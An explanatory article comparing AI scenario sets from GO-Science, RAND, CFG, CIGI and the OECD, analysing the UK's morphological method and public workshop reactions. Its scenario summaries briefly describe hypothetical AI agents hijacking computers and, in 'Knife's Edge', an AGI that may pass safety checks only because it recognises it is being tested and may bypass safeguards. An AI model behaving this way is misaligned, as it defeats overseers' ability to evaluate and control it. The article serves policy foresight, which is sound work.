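# Government and think-tank scenario sets for frontier AI

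## What these scenario sets are and who has written them

A scenario set is a group of contrasting accounts of the future that an organisation publishes for use together, without predicting that any one of them will come true. The form is older than AI policy. Shell publishes sets about energy, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes sets about climate. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, drew on both in its writing about AI. Since 2023, governments, international bodies and policy institutes have produced scenario sets for advanced AI so that officials can test their plans against several possible futures.

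An invented example shows how scenario planning differs from forecasting and risk assessment. Suppose a ministry must decide now how much computing capacity it will own in 2030. If AI progress is slow, its staff will use chatbots for drafting and search, and 10 units will be enough. If progress is fast, software agents will work through whole caseloads, and the ministry will need 100. A forecaster might put 70 per cent on slow and 30 per cent on fast, and calculate an expected need of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37 units. That would leave 27 units idle if progress is slow and the ministry 63 short if it is fast. A risk assessor would rank harms by likelihood and severity, perhaps comparing an outage with a leak of citizens' data. A scenario planner would test each plan in both futures without assigning odds to them. One plan that does tolerably in either is to build a small data centre and reserve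 land and a grid connection for a bigger one.

The ministry doesn't have to plan for the average, since it could ask forecasters for the whole spread of odds. The case for scenarios therefore depends on whether anyone can give useful odds. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises UK ministers, rests on the view that nobody can do so for AI. It holds that under deep uncertainty even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that collecting more data or calculating probabilities will not settle it. This is a little too strong, because more data does narrow the range, and GO-Science rewrote its own scenarios after three years of new evidence had made the old ones out of date. Still, if a decision is due this year, the ministry has to make it before more data arrives.

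### Why governments took up the form in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It reportedly had a million users within five days and 100 million within two months, according to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the first of the office's two sets. In March 2023 a large group of researchers and entrepreneurs signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

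Officials who asked experts for guidance got contradictory answers. Some experts wanted governments to treat the risk of human extinction as a global priority, while many others thought that risk very unlikely and wanted attention on the harms AI was already causing. Some people building the leading models expected machines with general human-level ability fairly soon, but sceptics doubted this would happen without new model designs. These views call for different policies, and a compromise between them would seem sensible to neither camp. A set of scenarios lets an official consider each view seriously in turn.

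The UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a discussion paper for it, *Frontier AI* (2023), on 25 October, with a companion paper on future risks for which GO-Science had consulted more than 50 experts between April and September. The scenarios came out of the same work. GO-Science developed them quickly to feed into the summit and warns that it may have missed evidence or perspectives. The scenario report is dated January 2024, but DSIT published it only on 28 April 2025, as an annex to the discussion paper.

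In the week of the summit, RAND, an American research organisation with a long history of defence work, published *AI and Geopolitics*, a first attempt to address the international side of the question. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) argued that governments would need new regulatory frameworks for AI whether or not it threatened human existence.

### The main sets

Five organisations have written the main sets, and GO-Science has written two. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) grew out of a 2023 essay and examines how very capable AI would affect the balance of power. CFG, in Brussels, wrote *The future of AI*. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 security officials, researchers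 and industry representatives together in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) presents the scenarios and summarises the discussion. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, issued its set as a working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which covers only how capable AI might become.

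| Set | Date | Looks ahead to | Futures | What varies | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, first set | Dated January 2024, published April 2025 | 2030 | 5 | Capability; ownership and access; safety; use; geopolitics | UK departments and experts working on AI policy |
| RAND (Pavel and colleagues) | July 2025 | The long run | 8 | How many actors develop the technology; which states gain or lose power | US policymakers |
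| CFG | July 2025 | About 2029 | 5, with two endings each | Speed of progress; concentration of development | Policymakers, chiefly European |
| CIGI (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) | Workshop March 2025, report 2026 | 2030 | 5 | Capability; controllability; number of leading developers and the gaps between them | Security officials and other policymakers |
| OECD (Hobbs and colleagues) | February 2026 | 2030 | 4 | Pace of capability progress | Governments |
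| GO-Science, second set | June 2026 | 2030 | 5 | Capability; distribution and access; security; adoption; labour displacement; global cooperation | UK policymakers, specialist or not |

Most of these sets stop at 2030, regardless of when they were written. GO-Science was looking seven years ahead in 2023 and less than four in June 2026, so its second set is much closer than its first to a planning document for the current budget round. RAND's set doesn't stop at 2030, and it also differs in content. Pavel and colleagues assume that human-level AI is possible and will transform the world, and vary only what follows, so an official who doubts that premise will find little to use there.

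The authors have also read and advised one another. CFG took the UK's use of the same selection method as support for its own choice. Cass-Beggs used to head strategic foresight at the OECD, whose foresight unit drafted the 2026 paper with comments from the UK delegation and a member of the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute then worked with GO-Science on the June 2026 set. When several sets agree that a future is plausible, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports would provide.

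Many related scenario exercises are meant for other readers. For example, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is written for business leaders.

### The basic terms

A *critical uncertainty* is a factor that matters greatly to the outcome and whose course is very uncertain, such as who will control the best models in 2030. The first UK set did not treat the continued improvement of leading models over the next few years as a critical uncertainty, because both the evidence and the experts suggested it would happen. GO-Science assumed it in all five futures and varied how far the improvement would go.

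A set is *policy-off* if its authors assume that the government using it takes no new action. That government can then *stress-test* a policy by checking how it performs in each scenario and where it fails. GO-Science also recommends *backcasting*, in which officials choose a future they want and work back to the steps that would lead to it.

*Frontier AI* means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the models it covers change over time. In October 2023 it covered GPT-4 and its few rivals, and in a scenario for 2030 it covers the most advanced models of that year.

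The meaning of *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is less settled. GO-Science's first set defines it as human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks. Pavel and colleagues require a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. AI could meet the first definition years before the second, since a machine that outperforms people at law, programming and biology but cannot run a negotiation would be AGI by the British definition but might not be by the American one. Several authors also discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people in all or nearly all fields.

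An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour) are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Its developer cannot recall it after release. In its scenarios, CFG counts an open-weight model as powerful if its training took more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. It is unrelated to the year in which a scenario ends. In its 2026 set, GO-Science cites time horizons for software tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. At the 50 per cent rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and GO-Science cautions that the result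 does not carry over to work in general. Hobbs and colleagues plot their four paths at 80 per cent, a stricter test that gives the same model a shorter horizon.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals or takes steps that its operators did not intend. The sets differ on whose goals or values the system should match. CFG uses the developer's goals as the standard, CIGI uses the user's intentions, and GO-Science's first set uses widely accepted social values. A model that shares a reckless developer's goals is aligned by CFG's standard but not by GO-Science's, so two reports can use "aligned AI" to describe quite different futures.

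### Where the designs part ways

GO-Science wrote both its sets "policy-off" for the UK, meaning that the UK government does not intervene. How far other governments cooperate or quarrel varies between scenarios. Leaving out UK policy lets officials test their own proposals. If a scenario already includes a licensing law, an official who wants to test one learns only what the scenario's writer thinks of it. The resulting world, in which ministers do nothing during seven years of upheaval, is one that GO-Science itself calls implausible.

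RAND and CFG build policy into their scenarios. In the first of RAND's eight, the United States comes out ahead partly because it and its allies keep advanced chips away from their rivals. This makes it easy to see how chip controls could matter, and Pavel and colleagues set out their assumptions for readers to question. But the scenario cannot test whether chip controls work, because RAND assumes they succeed. CIGI leaves policy out of its scenarios and lists a possible response next to each, such as promoting adoption and strengthening cyber defences if progress stalls, or cooperating internationally to prevent uncontrollable superintelligence. The OECD hardly has to decide where to put policy, since it describes what AI systems can do and leaves the consequences to others.

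The main sets differ less in how they treat likelihood, and none gives numerical probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out any outcome from a plateau at roughly today's level to systems that broadly surpass humans, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict. Pavel and colleagues gave no probabilities because they chose futures for their impact, arguing that a small chance of an enormous loss can justify preparation. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable.

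The scenario sets still include judgements of likelihood. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set probability aside and consider "What if they occurred?", but they also call a stall in AI progress unlikely. One of CFG's main conclusions is that futures without disruption are unlikely. Pavel and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do all human tasks by 2047. A reader deciding how to divide a budget would probably prefer these judgements as numbers that someone can check later.

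Some authors assign probabilities to their scenarios. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* gives a plateau a 5 per cent chance and continued progress at the present pace 50 per cent. An official who accepts those figures can see that a plan that works only if AI stops improving will probably fail, which four scenarios without probabilities would not show. If the 5 per cent estimate is badly wrong, however, it will mislead the official. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is even further from a scenario set because it is a single detailed storyline with two endings. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy. The title refers to the year they thought most likely for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

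Not every set includes a good future. GO-Science deliberately left one out of its first set. Most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action, which a policy-off scenario excludes, so the positive vision appears separately, as a destination for backcasting. Readers therefore can't use the five futures to test whether a precaution would waste money if AI goes well. The 2026 set is milder, and one of its futures has an economic boom and mostly secure systems. CIGI's organisers chose their scenarios to expose neglected security risks and did not aim for balance.

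RAND includes futures that are good for the United States, a narrower category than good futures in general. CFG gives each of its scenarios two endings. In the fairly cheerful first ending of its plateau scenario, progress levels off and AI becomes a cheap, ordinary tool. In the second, criminals get hold of a powerful open-weight model after a research group has broken its safeguards. The two endings first diverge on whether one company's enormous training run succeeds, which European officials cannot decide.

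## How the UK reduced 32 possible futures to five

For its first scenario set, GO-Science chose five uncertainties about AI, gave each two possible outcomes for 2030, and narrowed the 32 resulting combinations to five. It combined a method from its own Futures Toolkit, in which experts discuss possible futures in workshops, with *morphological analysis*, which means listing the possible outcomes of several factors and removing combinations whose outcomes do not fit together. Workshop members tend to produce the futures they already had in mind, so working from a full list makes them consider some that nobody would have proposed.

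### Choosing what to vary

Desk research and expert workshops produced a list of *sub-uncertainties*, narrower questions such as whether AI systems will improve themselves or how the public will feel about them. GO-Science counts 27 of these, although its table has 28 or 29 entries, depending on whether "access" and "closed vs open source models" are one item. GO-Science grouped them into five critical uncertainties and drew an *axis of uncertainty* for each, a scale between two outcomes that are extreme but plausible by 2030.

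| Critical uncertainty | Some of the questions grouped under it | Low end of the axis | High end of the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Generality, autonomy, self-improvement, grasp of the physical world | Gradual improvement; systems respond to requests under human oversight | Early AGI that sets its own goals, improves itself and acts in the physical world |
| Ownership and access | Market structure, investment, data, computing power | Large companies own most systems and control how people reach them; data and chips are scarce | More start-ups and open source; people run models locally; data and chips are plentiful |
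| Safety | Controllability, interpretability, bias, AI in critical systems | Safety work lags behind; models can make biased decisions; some critical systems depend on AI too soon | Safety work keeps pace; models are interpretable and follow widely accepted values |
| Level of use | Skills, business adoption, misuse, public sentiment | Few attractive products; government and business ignore public views; sentiment is negative | AI is part of many daily practices; government and business consult the public; sentiment is positive |
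| Global cooperation | Conflict, supply chains, cooperation on climate | Countries withhold resources and regulate in different directions | Countries share resources and align their regulations |

The office left some developments out of the axes. It assumed that leading models would keep improving in every future, and that three other trends would occur to some extent in all of them: a few companies stay at or near the frontier, existing harms get worse, and machine learning spreads further through online services. It also set aside ten "wildcards", two for each uncertainty, which it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. They include superintelligence and a security breach that makes a leading company's models available to anyone. Once a plan has coped with the main scenarios, an official can use a wildcard to test it against a sudden shock.

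Each end of an axis combines several conditions that don't always occur together. The open-access end includes a plentiful supply of chips, yet in Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers reach the frontier partly because chips are scarce and they have learned to manage with fewer. The axis for use has a similar fault. It combines heavy use with public approval, so it has no place for AI that is widely used and widely resented. That is roughly what happens in AI Disrupts the Workforce, where businesses deploy AI across the economy and the public turns against it. Its score for use is 3 out of 5, which looks like moderate use. In 2026 the office gave job losses an axis of their own.

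### Ruling out combinations

Five axes with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. GO-Science used morphological analysis and what it called impact mapping to test each outcome against every other, then removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent.

Testing outcomes in pairs saves a lot of work because each pair that the experts reject rules out 8 of the 32 combinations. Fixing the outcomes on two axes leaves three free, and 2³ = 8. The five axes form ten pairs, each with four possible pairs of outcomes, which makes 40 judgements in all. With capability and access, for example, the four pairs are low with controlled, low with open, high with controlled and high with open.

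Thirteen combinations survived, so the office removed 19. The rejected pairs overlap, because one combination can contain several of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the experts had rejected these four pairs:

| Rejected pair | Combinations containing it | Of these, not yet removed | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access and high safety | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Open access and high use | 8 | 4 | 20 |
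| High use and low capability | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Low capability and high cooperation | 8 | 3 | 13 |

Four is also the smallest number of rejected pairs that could leave 13 combinations, provided the office removed combinations only by rejecting pairs. Because 13 is odd, every axis must appear in at least one rejected pair. If an axis appeared in none, the surviving combinations would come in twos, identical except on that axis, so their number would be even. At least three pairs are needed to cover all five axes, and any three that do so leave either 12 or 15 combinations.

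Neither the method chapter nor the evidence chapter identifies the pairs that GO-Science rejected, and GO-Science did not list the 13 shortlisted combinations. This is a weakness because the method's advantage over a workshop is that others can check it. An official who wonders why a particular future was left out can't tell whether the experts found it incoherent or preferred others.

The office published the 14 pairs, out of 40, that its experts thought fitted together best, with short reasons. The experts linked high capability to controlled access because better models would probably still need computing power and data that only large firms can afford. They also linked high capability to low cooperation, because countries might race one another. They linked open access to low safety because authorities would find dispersed systems harder to monitor. They linked both high and low capability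 to low safety, because fast progress outruns the safeguards, while slow progress may produce many different weaker systems that are hard to regulate.

GO-Science concedes that two outcomes per axis are an "unrealistically binary simplification", but says it needed them to reach a manageable number of scenarios and restored the detail afterwards. "Needed" is too strong. Adding a middle outcome to each axis would have produced 3⁵ = 243 combinations, but a computer could have eliminated the inconsistent ones. The experts would have had to judge nine outcome pairs for each of the ten pairs of axes, or 90 in total. That is a little over twice the work, which would have been hard to fit in before the summit but not impossible. The middle outcomes also matter because four of the 25 scores in the finished set are 3s, which means the office added by hand some outcomes that its pairwise checks had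 never covered.

### The vote and the scores

Experts then voted on the 13 combinations, which helped the office settle on five that it considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting". In its 2026 account of the vote, the office instead wrote "diverse and informative". It did not publish vote counts or say how many people voted. The figure of more than 70 experts covers workshops and rounds of peer review, so it is not the number of voters.

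*Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), the UK government paper in which the five futures first appeared, credits the scenario work to more than 30 experts from industry and academia, with input from numerous government departments. The acknowledgements, which cover the whole paper, name 50 people. Seven worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a range of British universities. The list also includes Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty of the OECD, who later wrote the OECD's own set of scenarios.

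The same paper warns that AI companies have clear incentives to keep up interest in their technology, and that many people who expect AGI soon have a commercial stake in it. Nothing published shows that company staff swayed the vote, and in one of the five chosen futures AI disappoints investors. But outsiders can't check whether staff influenced the result without the vote counts.

GO-Science scored the finished scenarios from 1 to 5 on each axis. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, powerful open-source systems escape control. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, large firms automate jobs with narrow systems. In the "Wild West", there are many moderately capable systems and a lot of crime. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge centres on one company's claim to have built AGI. In AI Disappoints, progress is slow.

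| Axis | Unpredictable | Workforce | Wild West | Knife's Edge | Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access (5 = open) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety (5 = safe) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Readers can use the scores to check whether the five scenarios are diverse. A simple way to compare two scenarios is to add up their differences on the five axes. For Unpredictable Advanced AI and AI Disappoints, the sum is 4 + 4 + 3 + 0 + 2 = 13, out of a maximum of 20 for two scenarios at opposite ends of every axis.

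| Distance | Workforce | Wild West | Knife's Edge | Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Workforce | | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Wild West | | | 10 | 10 |
| Knife's Edge | | | | 8 |

Unpredictable Advanced AI is only 5 away from the Wild West, and AI Disrupts the Workforce is only 5 away from Knife's Edge. The set is therefore closer to two families and an outlier than to five separate worlds. The first family has open, unsafe AI, the second has capable AI in the hands of large companies, and AI Disappoints is some way from both. If the office had placed five futures at the ends of the axes and spread them as widely as possible, the closest two would have been 8 apart, assuming the right combinations had survived the earlier checks.

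A vote is a poor way to get variety, since people judge each future on its merits and two similar ones can both be popular. The measure also has limits, because it gives a point on every axis the same weight. Unpredictable Advanced AI and the Wild West differ by only 2 points on capability, but because of that gap, terrorists work on bioweapons in the first while criminals clone voices in the second, and a security official would want both scenarios.

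Choosing futures partly because they are interesting suits the office's principle that scenarios should be "stretching" and depart from what policymakers regard as business as usual, and it helps planners who need surprises. But a future in which everything turns out middling was unlikely to be chosen, however probable it was, so a reader who takes the five as a sample of what may happen will overestimate the chance of dramatic outcomes.

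### Futures the set leaves out

No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation. This limits what the set can show about stronger international collaboration, which the office names as one of three "low regret" actions, meaning ones that would help whatever happens. The five futures show countries struggling when they fail to cooperate, but not how much would be left to do if they cooperated well, or whether a British plan that relies on close partners would work if Britain had them.

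Access always scores 1 or 5, so no future covers a middle case, such as one in which the best models stay closed while open-weight models a year behind them handle most tasks. Access is also correlated with safety. The two open futures score 1 and 2 for safety, and the three controlled ones score 4, 5 and 4. If a policy fails only in the two open futures, an official can't tell whether openness or poor safety caused the failure.

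Yet the office's own evidence describes both missing cases. Open systems might turn out fairly safe because a large community of developers can look for faults. According to the UK government paper, if only a few closed models underlie everything, a safety failure or hidden bias in one could spread through the whole system.

The finished scores give some clue to which pairs of outcomes the pairwise checks removed, because any pair that appears in a finished scenario presumably passed. If scores of 1 and 2 count as low, 4 and 5 count as high, and 3s are left out, 24 of the 40 pairs appear in the five scenarios. Another five are among those the experts thought fitted best. The checks must have removed at least four of the remaining 11, which include open access with high safety and controlled access with low safety. Five of the 11 involve high cooperation. This inference assumes that the office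 did not move a scenario to the other end of an axis while writing it up.

Some of the scores are also doubtful. AI Disrupts the Workforce gets full marks for safety, although its firms rush AI into decisions about people without effective checks for bias, and the safety axis places biased decisions at the unsafe end. Knife's Edge gets 4 for safety, although its central system may be impossible to evaluate fully. An official looking for a closed but unsafe future could reasonably use Knife's Edge despite that score.

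### Writing without British policy, and without a good future

The policy-off rule, which keeps new British policy out of all five futures, suits departments that want to test their own ideas, but the axes don't fully exclude policy. Government consults the public about AI at the high end of the use scale. Countries align their regulations at the high end of the cooperation scale, and the UK could hardly take part without regulating. This may be why no future scores 4 or 5 on cooperation, though GO-Science doesn't give this reason.

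Leaving out a good future on the ground that it would need government action is harder to defend. Such a future is one of the most coherent of the 32, based on the experts' published judgements. If a combination scores one point for each of the 14 best-fitting pairs it contains, only three combinations reach the highest score of six. One has high capability, controlled access, high safety, heavy use and strong cooperation, and is clearly the good future. The second is Unpredictable Advanced AI. The third differs from the second only in having low capability, and the Wild West partly resembles it. AI Disappoints, which made the final five, scores zero, or two if its middling cooperation counts as high.

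The count is rough, since the office called the published pairs "a few key examples" and a pair missing from the list may still be plausible. The office could also fairly reply that a future may be internally consistent but out of reach unless governments act. But the office itself warned against overstating the influence of any single government, and the rule excludes only British action. If British action has a modest effect on the world, other governments and the companies could bring about a good future without it.

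The better defence of focusing on problems is that officials had a few hours for an exercise and learned more from scenarios in which things go wrong. The separate positive vision describes benefits to the economy, public services, science and society, but it has no scores and no sequence of events leading to 2030, so officials can't test a plan against it as they can with the five scenarios.

### From October 2023 to April 2025

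Most of these choices date from the months before the AI Safety Summit. The government published a shortened version of the five futures in *Future risks of frontier AI* on 25 October 2023. The paper thanks its contributors for working to "often unreasonable deadlines". It describes the method in one paragraph, gives no scores, and says twice that a fuller Foresight report will follow "shortly", with more detail on how the office made the scenarios.

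The full report took much longer. The text of the GO-Science report is dated January 2024 and refers to the summit as a past event, so the office was still writing after the first days of November. DSIT published the report eighteen months after the promise and did not explain the delay in its update note. Until then, outside readers had the stories but not the axes, the shortlist of 13 or the scores.

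Haste is a good excuse for using two-outcome axes and a quick vote. But the report should have included the rejected pairs, because the office finished it at least two months after the summit and the government then held it for more than a year. A one-page grid of the 40 judgements would have been enough.

The delay also weakened the scenarios somewhat. Each one lists "key turning points in 2025", meant to show how the world of 2023 could become the world of 2030, but nearly four months of 2025 had passed when the report came out.

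## The five UK futures of 2023 and the public's judgement of them

The five stories focus on the UK, and each has between two and four turning points in 2025. After that they give only loose dates such as "the late 2020s", so officials have few ways to check which one is coming true. GO-Science put the most extreme developments of each kind in one story and assumed that milder versions occur in the others.

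### Unpredictable Advanced AI

In 2025 a conflict disrupts supplies of advanced chips, and only the big AI companies can afford what is left. Open-source developers turn to systems that need less computing power. Several prominent engineers, worried that a few firms hold too much power, leave the big companies to join them. In the late 2020s these developers combine several narrow systems into *agents*, programs that plan and carry out long tasks on their own.

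The agents in this scenario work out their own steps towards a goal and learn to use new software as they go, with little regard for side effects. Some pirate software or hijack other people's computers. The big companies catch up within weeks, but by then criminals and hostile states have the tools too. Attackers hit British infrastructure and public services, and by 2030 the intelligence services know of terrorist groups developing bioweapons. The shorter version in the UK government paper of October 2023 ends there, while the full report adds that a successful plot seems only a matter of time.

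In this scenario, the British public is divided. Academics have used the same AI agents to develop vaccines and materials for storing energy, and start-ups with skilled staff have overtaken cautious large firms. People without those skills are falling behind, and cyber-attacks have begun to damage the economy.

### AI Disrupts the Workforce

In this future, AI does what most businesses expect, and it causes problems because it works so well. A worldwide shortage of data centres in 2025 pushes developers towards narrow systems, which need less computing power and turn out to sell better. Inflation lasts longer than expected and labour stays expensive compared with AI, so firms replace staff.

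By 2030 a few technology giants control systems that can drive taxis and lorries, do accounts and operate robots. IT, accounting and transport change most, while heavily regulated industries such as construction change less. Employment falls overall and poverty rises. A new class of "AI managers", who supervise and adjust the systems, does well. Other workers protest and strike, though strikes have little effect in industries that no longer need many people. Goods get cheaper and tax revenue grows. Young people compete for jobs in hospitality and entertainment, which still need workers to be there in person.

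### AI "Wild West"

In 2025, criminals can get add-ons for open-source language models that make phishing and identity theft easy. New social and shopping platforms open before their owners have worked out how to moderate them. Suppliers in authoritarian states start selling cheap, capable AI services abroad, and some British people and firms buy them.

AI is only moderately capable in 2030, but it comes from many suppliers in many countries. Users can clone a voice, or produce text and video that are almost impossible to tell from human work. The mainstream companies have fairly good safety systems, so most of the harm comes from deliberate misuse, in volumes that overwhelm the authorities. Organised criminals defraud large numbers of people, and foreign states steal trade secrets. Schools struggle to teach children who are no longer sure what counts as a fact. Programmers lose jobs, although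 new digital businesses make up for some of the losses. Democratic governments can agree on a response with each other, but not with the states whose products they suspect of spying.

### Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge

For most of the decade this future goes well. In 2025 a new model design ends fears that AI progress is stalling, and an AI system drives a major medical breakthrough. Firms that use AI to support their staff outperform firms that lay staff off. By the late 2020s most people are happy to have an AI personal assistant, and some employers have shortened the working week. The UK does not lead in AI but has had most of the benefits.

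Then a large technology company launches a service it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can work on one task for days or weeks, sets its own sub-goals and can control robots. It has passed the agreed safety checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves well because it is safe or because it recognises that it is being tested. In the October 2023 version, "cautious testing" suggests it may be able to improve itself. In the full report, there is "convincing evidence" that it might do so rapidly, though safety measures have contained this so far.

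The scenario stops before any catastrophe. By then people and businesses rely on AI so heavily that pausing it would be hard. Some experts GO-Science consulted thought such outcomes implausible by 2030, while others thought the scenario plausible enough to plan for.

### AI Disappoints

Developers delay several high-profile systems in 2025 because the systems make too many mistakes. Investors pull out, causing a brief financial crisis, and many start-ups go bankrupt. Money moves to fusion energy and quantum computing. In 2030 AI still gets facts wrong and struggles with complex reasoning and high-quality video, and only organisations that have overcome the practical obstacles use semi-autonomous agents. The big companies still lead, but open-source developers have had a chance to catch up.

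In one of the five futures, most British jobs have changed little and productivity has barely improved. Slow progress has given safety researchers time to make several breakthroughs, but inaccurate systems still make unsound decisions about people, and criminals use AI against vulnerable groups. Some companies hide the AI in their products because they fear losing sales, which could make the technology harder to regulate.

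### Who uses AI in each future

GO-Science also set levels of AI adoption for 2030. It took them from the stories and not from any quantitative study.

| Future | Higher-skilled people | Lower-skilled people | Large firms | Start-ups | Public sector | UK | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | High | Low | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium low |
| Workforce | High | Low | High | High | Low | Medium high | Medium high |
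| Wild West | High | Medium low | Medium | High | Medium low | Medium | Medium high |
| Knife's Edge | High | Medium high | High | Medium low | Medium low | Medium high | High |
| Disappoints | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

In all five scenarios, public sector use of AI stays at medium low or below. This is an odd gap in a collection written for government departments, because officials get no scenario showing what could go wrong once public services depend on AI.

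### The good future outside the set

The office kept its positive future out of the set because reaching it would probably take government action. In that future, AI raises productivity and the UK exports advanced systems. Health workers spend less time on paperwork and more with patients, and pupils get teaching suited to their needs. Researchers find new drugs and energy materials faster. AI companions reduce loneliness, and people have more free time.

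GO-Science said that personalised services would probably need more personal data, and that driverless cars could free up parking space but also put more traffic on the roads. It also said that people would have to trust AI before letting it into their private lives, so the technology would need to be more accurate and less biased.

Some of these benefits also appear in the five stories, such as the vaccines in Unpredictable Advanced AI. Knife's Edge is close to the positive vision until the AGI launch, so an official who wants to test plans against a good future could use that story and end it a year or two early.

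### What 32 members of the public thought

GO-Science had the research company Thinks ask members of the public about the five futures, with support from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. Thinks brought together 32 people in three places. Each attended two workshops, the first face to face and the second online. GO-Science describes the participants as diverse in demographics and in their opinions on AI, but does not name the places or explain how Thinks recruited them.

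Participants in the first workshop began with what they already knew about AI. They then discussed how much weight the UK should give to four factors: safety, capability, use and constraints (including regulation and shortages of data and computing power). Facilitators then showed them summaries of the five futures, with other prompts, and asked about the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each. The facilitators explained that the futures were deliberately bleak and that better ones were possible. Participants then reconsidered the four factors. In the second workshop, they reviewed the researchers' findings from the first, chose the most important risks and opportunities, and discussed who should act on them.

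| Future | Was it plausible? | Main worries | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | Largely; some thought it had already begun | Accidents, misuse, terrorism | Medical advances |
| Workforce | Inevitable, backlash included; a few expected only "teething problems" | Job losses, inequality | Easier work |
| Wild West | Somewhat, if government regulates badly | Sophisticated fraud, dependence on AI | Help with chores and health |
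| Knife's Edge | Mixed views; some found it quite plausible | Loss of human autonomy, AI getting past security | AI assistants, safer driverless cars |
| Disappoints | Split between memories of past hype and belief that society would push AI forward | Wasted resources | Avoiding the other four |

Workshop participants liked AI Disappoints best. One said that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here". All five futures were bleak and participants picked the mildest, so their choice is poor evidence that people want AI to fail. Some wanted to relax its constraints a little to get more out of the technology.

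Knife's Edge seems to have frightened people most, perhaps partly because of how it was worded. The chapter on the workshops summarises this future as one in which a system may be able to "bypass safety systems", while the report's main summary says only that the system may be impossible to evaluate fully. The office did not publish the material that participants saw.

The main finding was that participants wanted safety measures in place before AI became more capable. They would accept less capable AI in return, though not AI too weak to be useful. But the definitions they were given made this answer likely. A safer system was defined as less likely to make mistakes or be misused, and a more capable one as, among other things, more accurate. Accuracy was therefore part of both definitions, and hardly anyone would argue for more mistakes and misuse. It would have been more revealing to ask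 how long participants would wait for a new cancer drug in exchange for safer AI.

A study of 32 people is too small to measure public opinion. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error on an evenly split question would be about 17 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 32) ≈ 0.17). The participants also talked in groups, where they could influence one another. Their agreement on safety is stronger evidence than the other findings, because people with differing opinions on AI would be unlikely to agree by chance if the country were evenly divided. The bleak futures probably made participants more cautious, but they had voiced more concern than excitement before seeing the futures. GO-Science accepts that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it should have been, and the experts it consulted wanted a large public dialogue.

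Small workshops are better at finding questions that experts have missed. Participants discussing AI Disrupts the Workforce asked how the economy could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. In the scenario, jobs and wages fall while tax revenue rises, with no explanation of who buys the extra output. The buyers might be foreign customers or the owners of AI firms, but an official using the scenario to test a tax policy would need to know which.

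Participants held government and regulators responsible for safe AI and for protecting jobs. They wanted ministers to stop companies making people redundant and to use taxes to pay for retraining. The office drew three messages for policymakers from the workshops, but all three were about considering how to communicate with the public, which does little to address participants' requests for regulation and redistribution.

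### The findings across all five

GO-Science published 12 key findings, two of which report the public's views. Others are general, such as that AI could bring large benefits and new risks. Two more largely restate trends the office had assumed in all five futures: today's harms get worse, and a few large companies lead frontier AI for the next few years.

Several of the specific findings are each clearest in one scenario. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" shows that narrow systems can cause upheaval, and that well-intentioned use can do harm even when the technology works. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" provides the main argument for laws that cover anyone who adapts an open model, not just its original developer. "Knife's Edge" shows why nobody can test a very general system for every possible use, and how much power its owner would hold. An official who finds one of these scenarios far-fetched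 will probably give less weight to the findings it illustrates.

The office's three "low regret" areas are reducing bias, improving AI skills and strengthening international collaboration. The case for improving skills is convincing, but each scenario calls for different training, and a government that spent its whole budget on one kind could easily regret it. Workers need retraining in AI Disrupts the Workforce, while in the Wild West everyone needs help to recognise AI-generated content. Businesses in AI Disappoints lack data and software engineers, and in Knife's Edge people risk forgetting how to do things without AI.

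The case for tackling bias is less consistent across the five scenarios. Biased decisions cause harm in AI Disrupts the Workforce and AI Disappoints, but they play little or no part in the other three.

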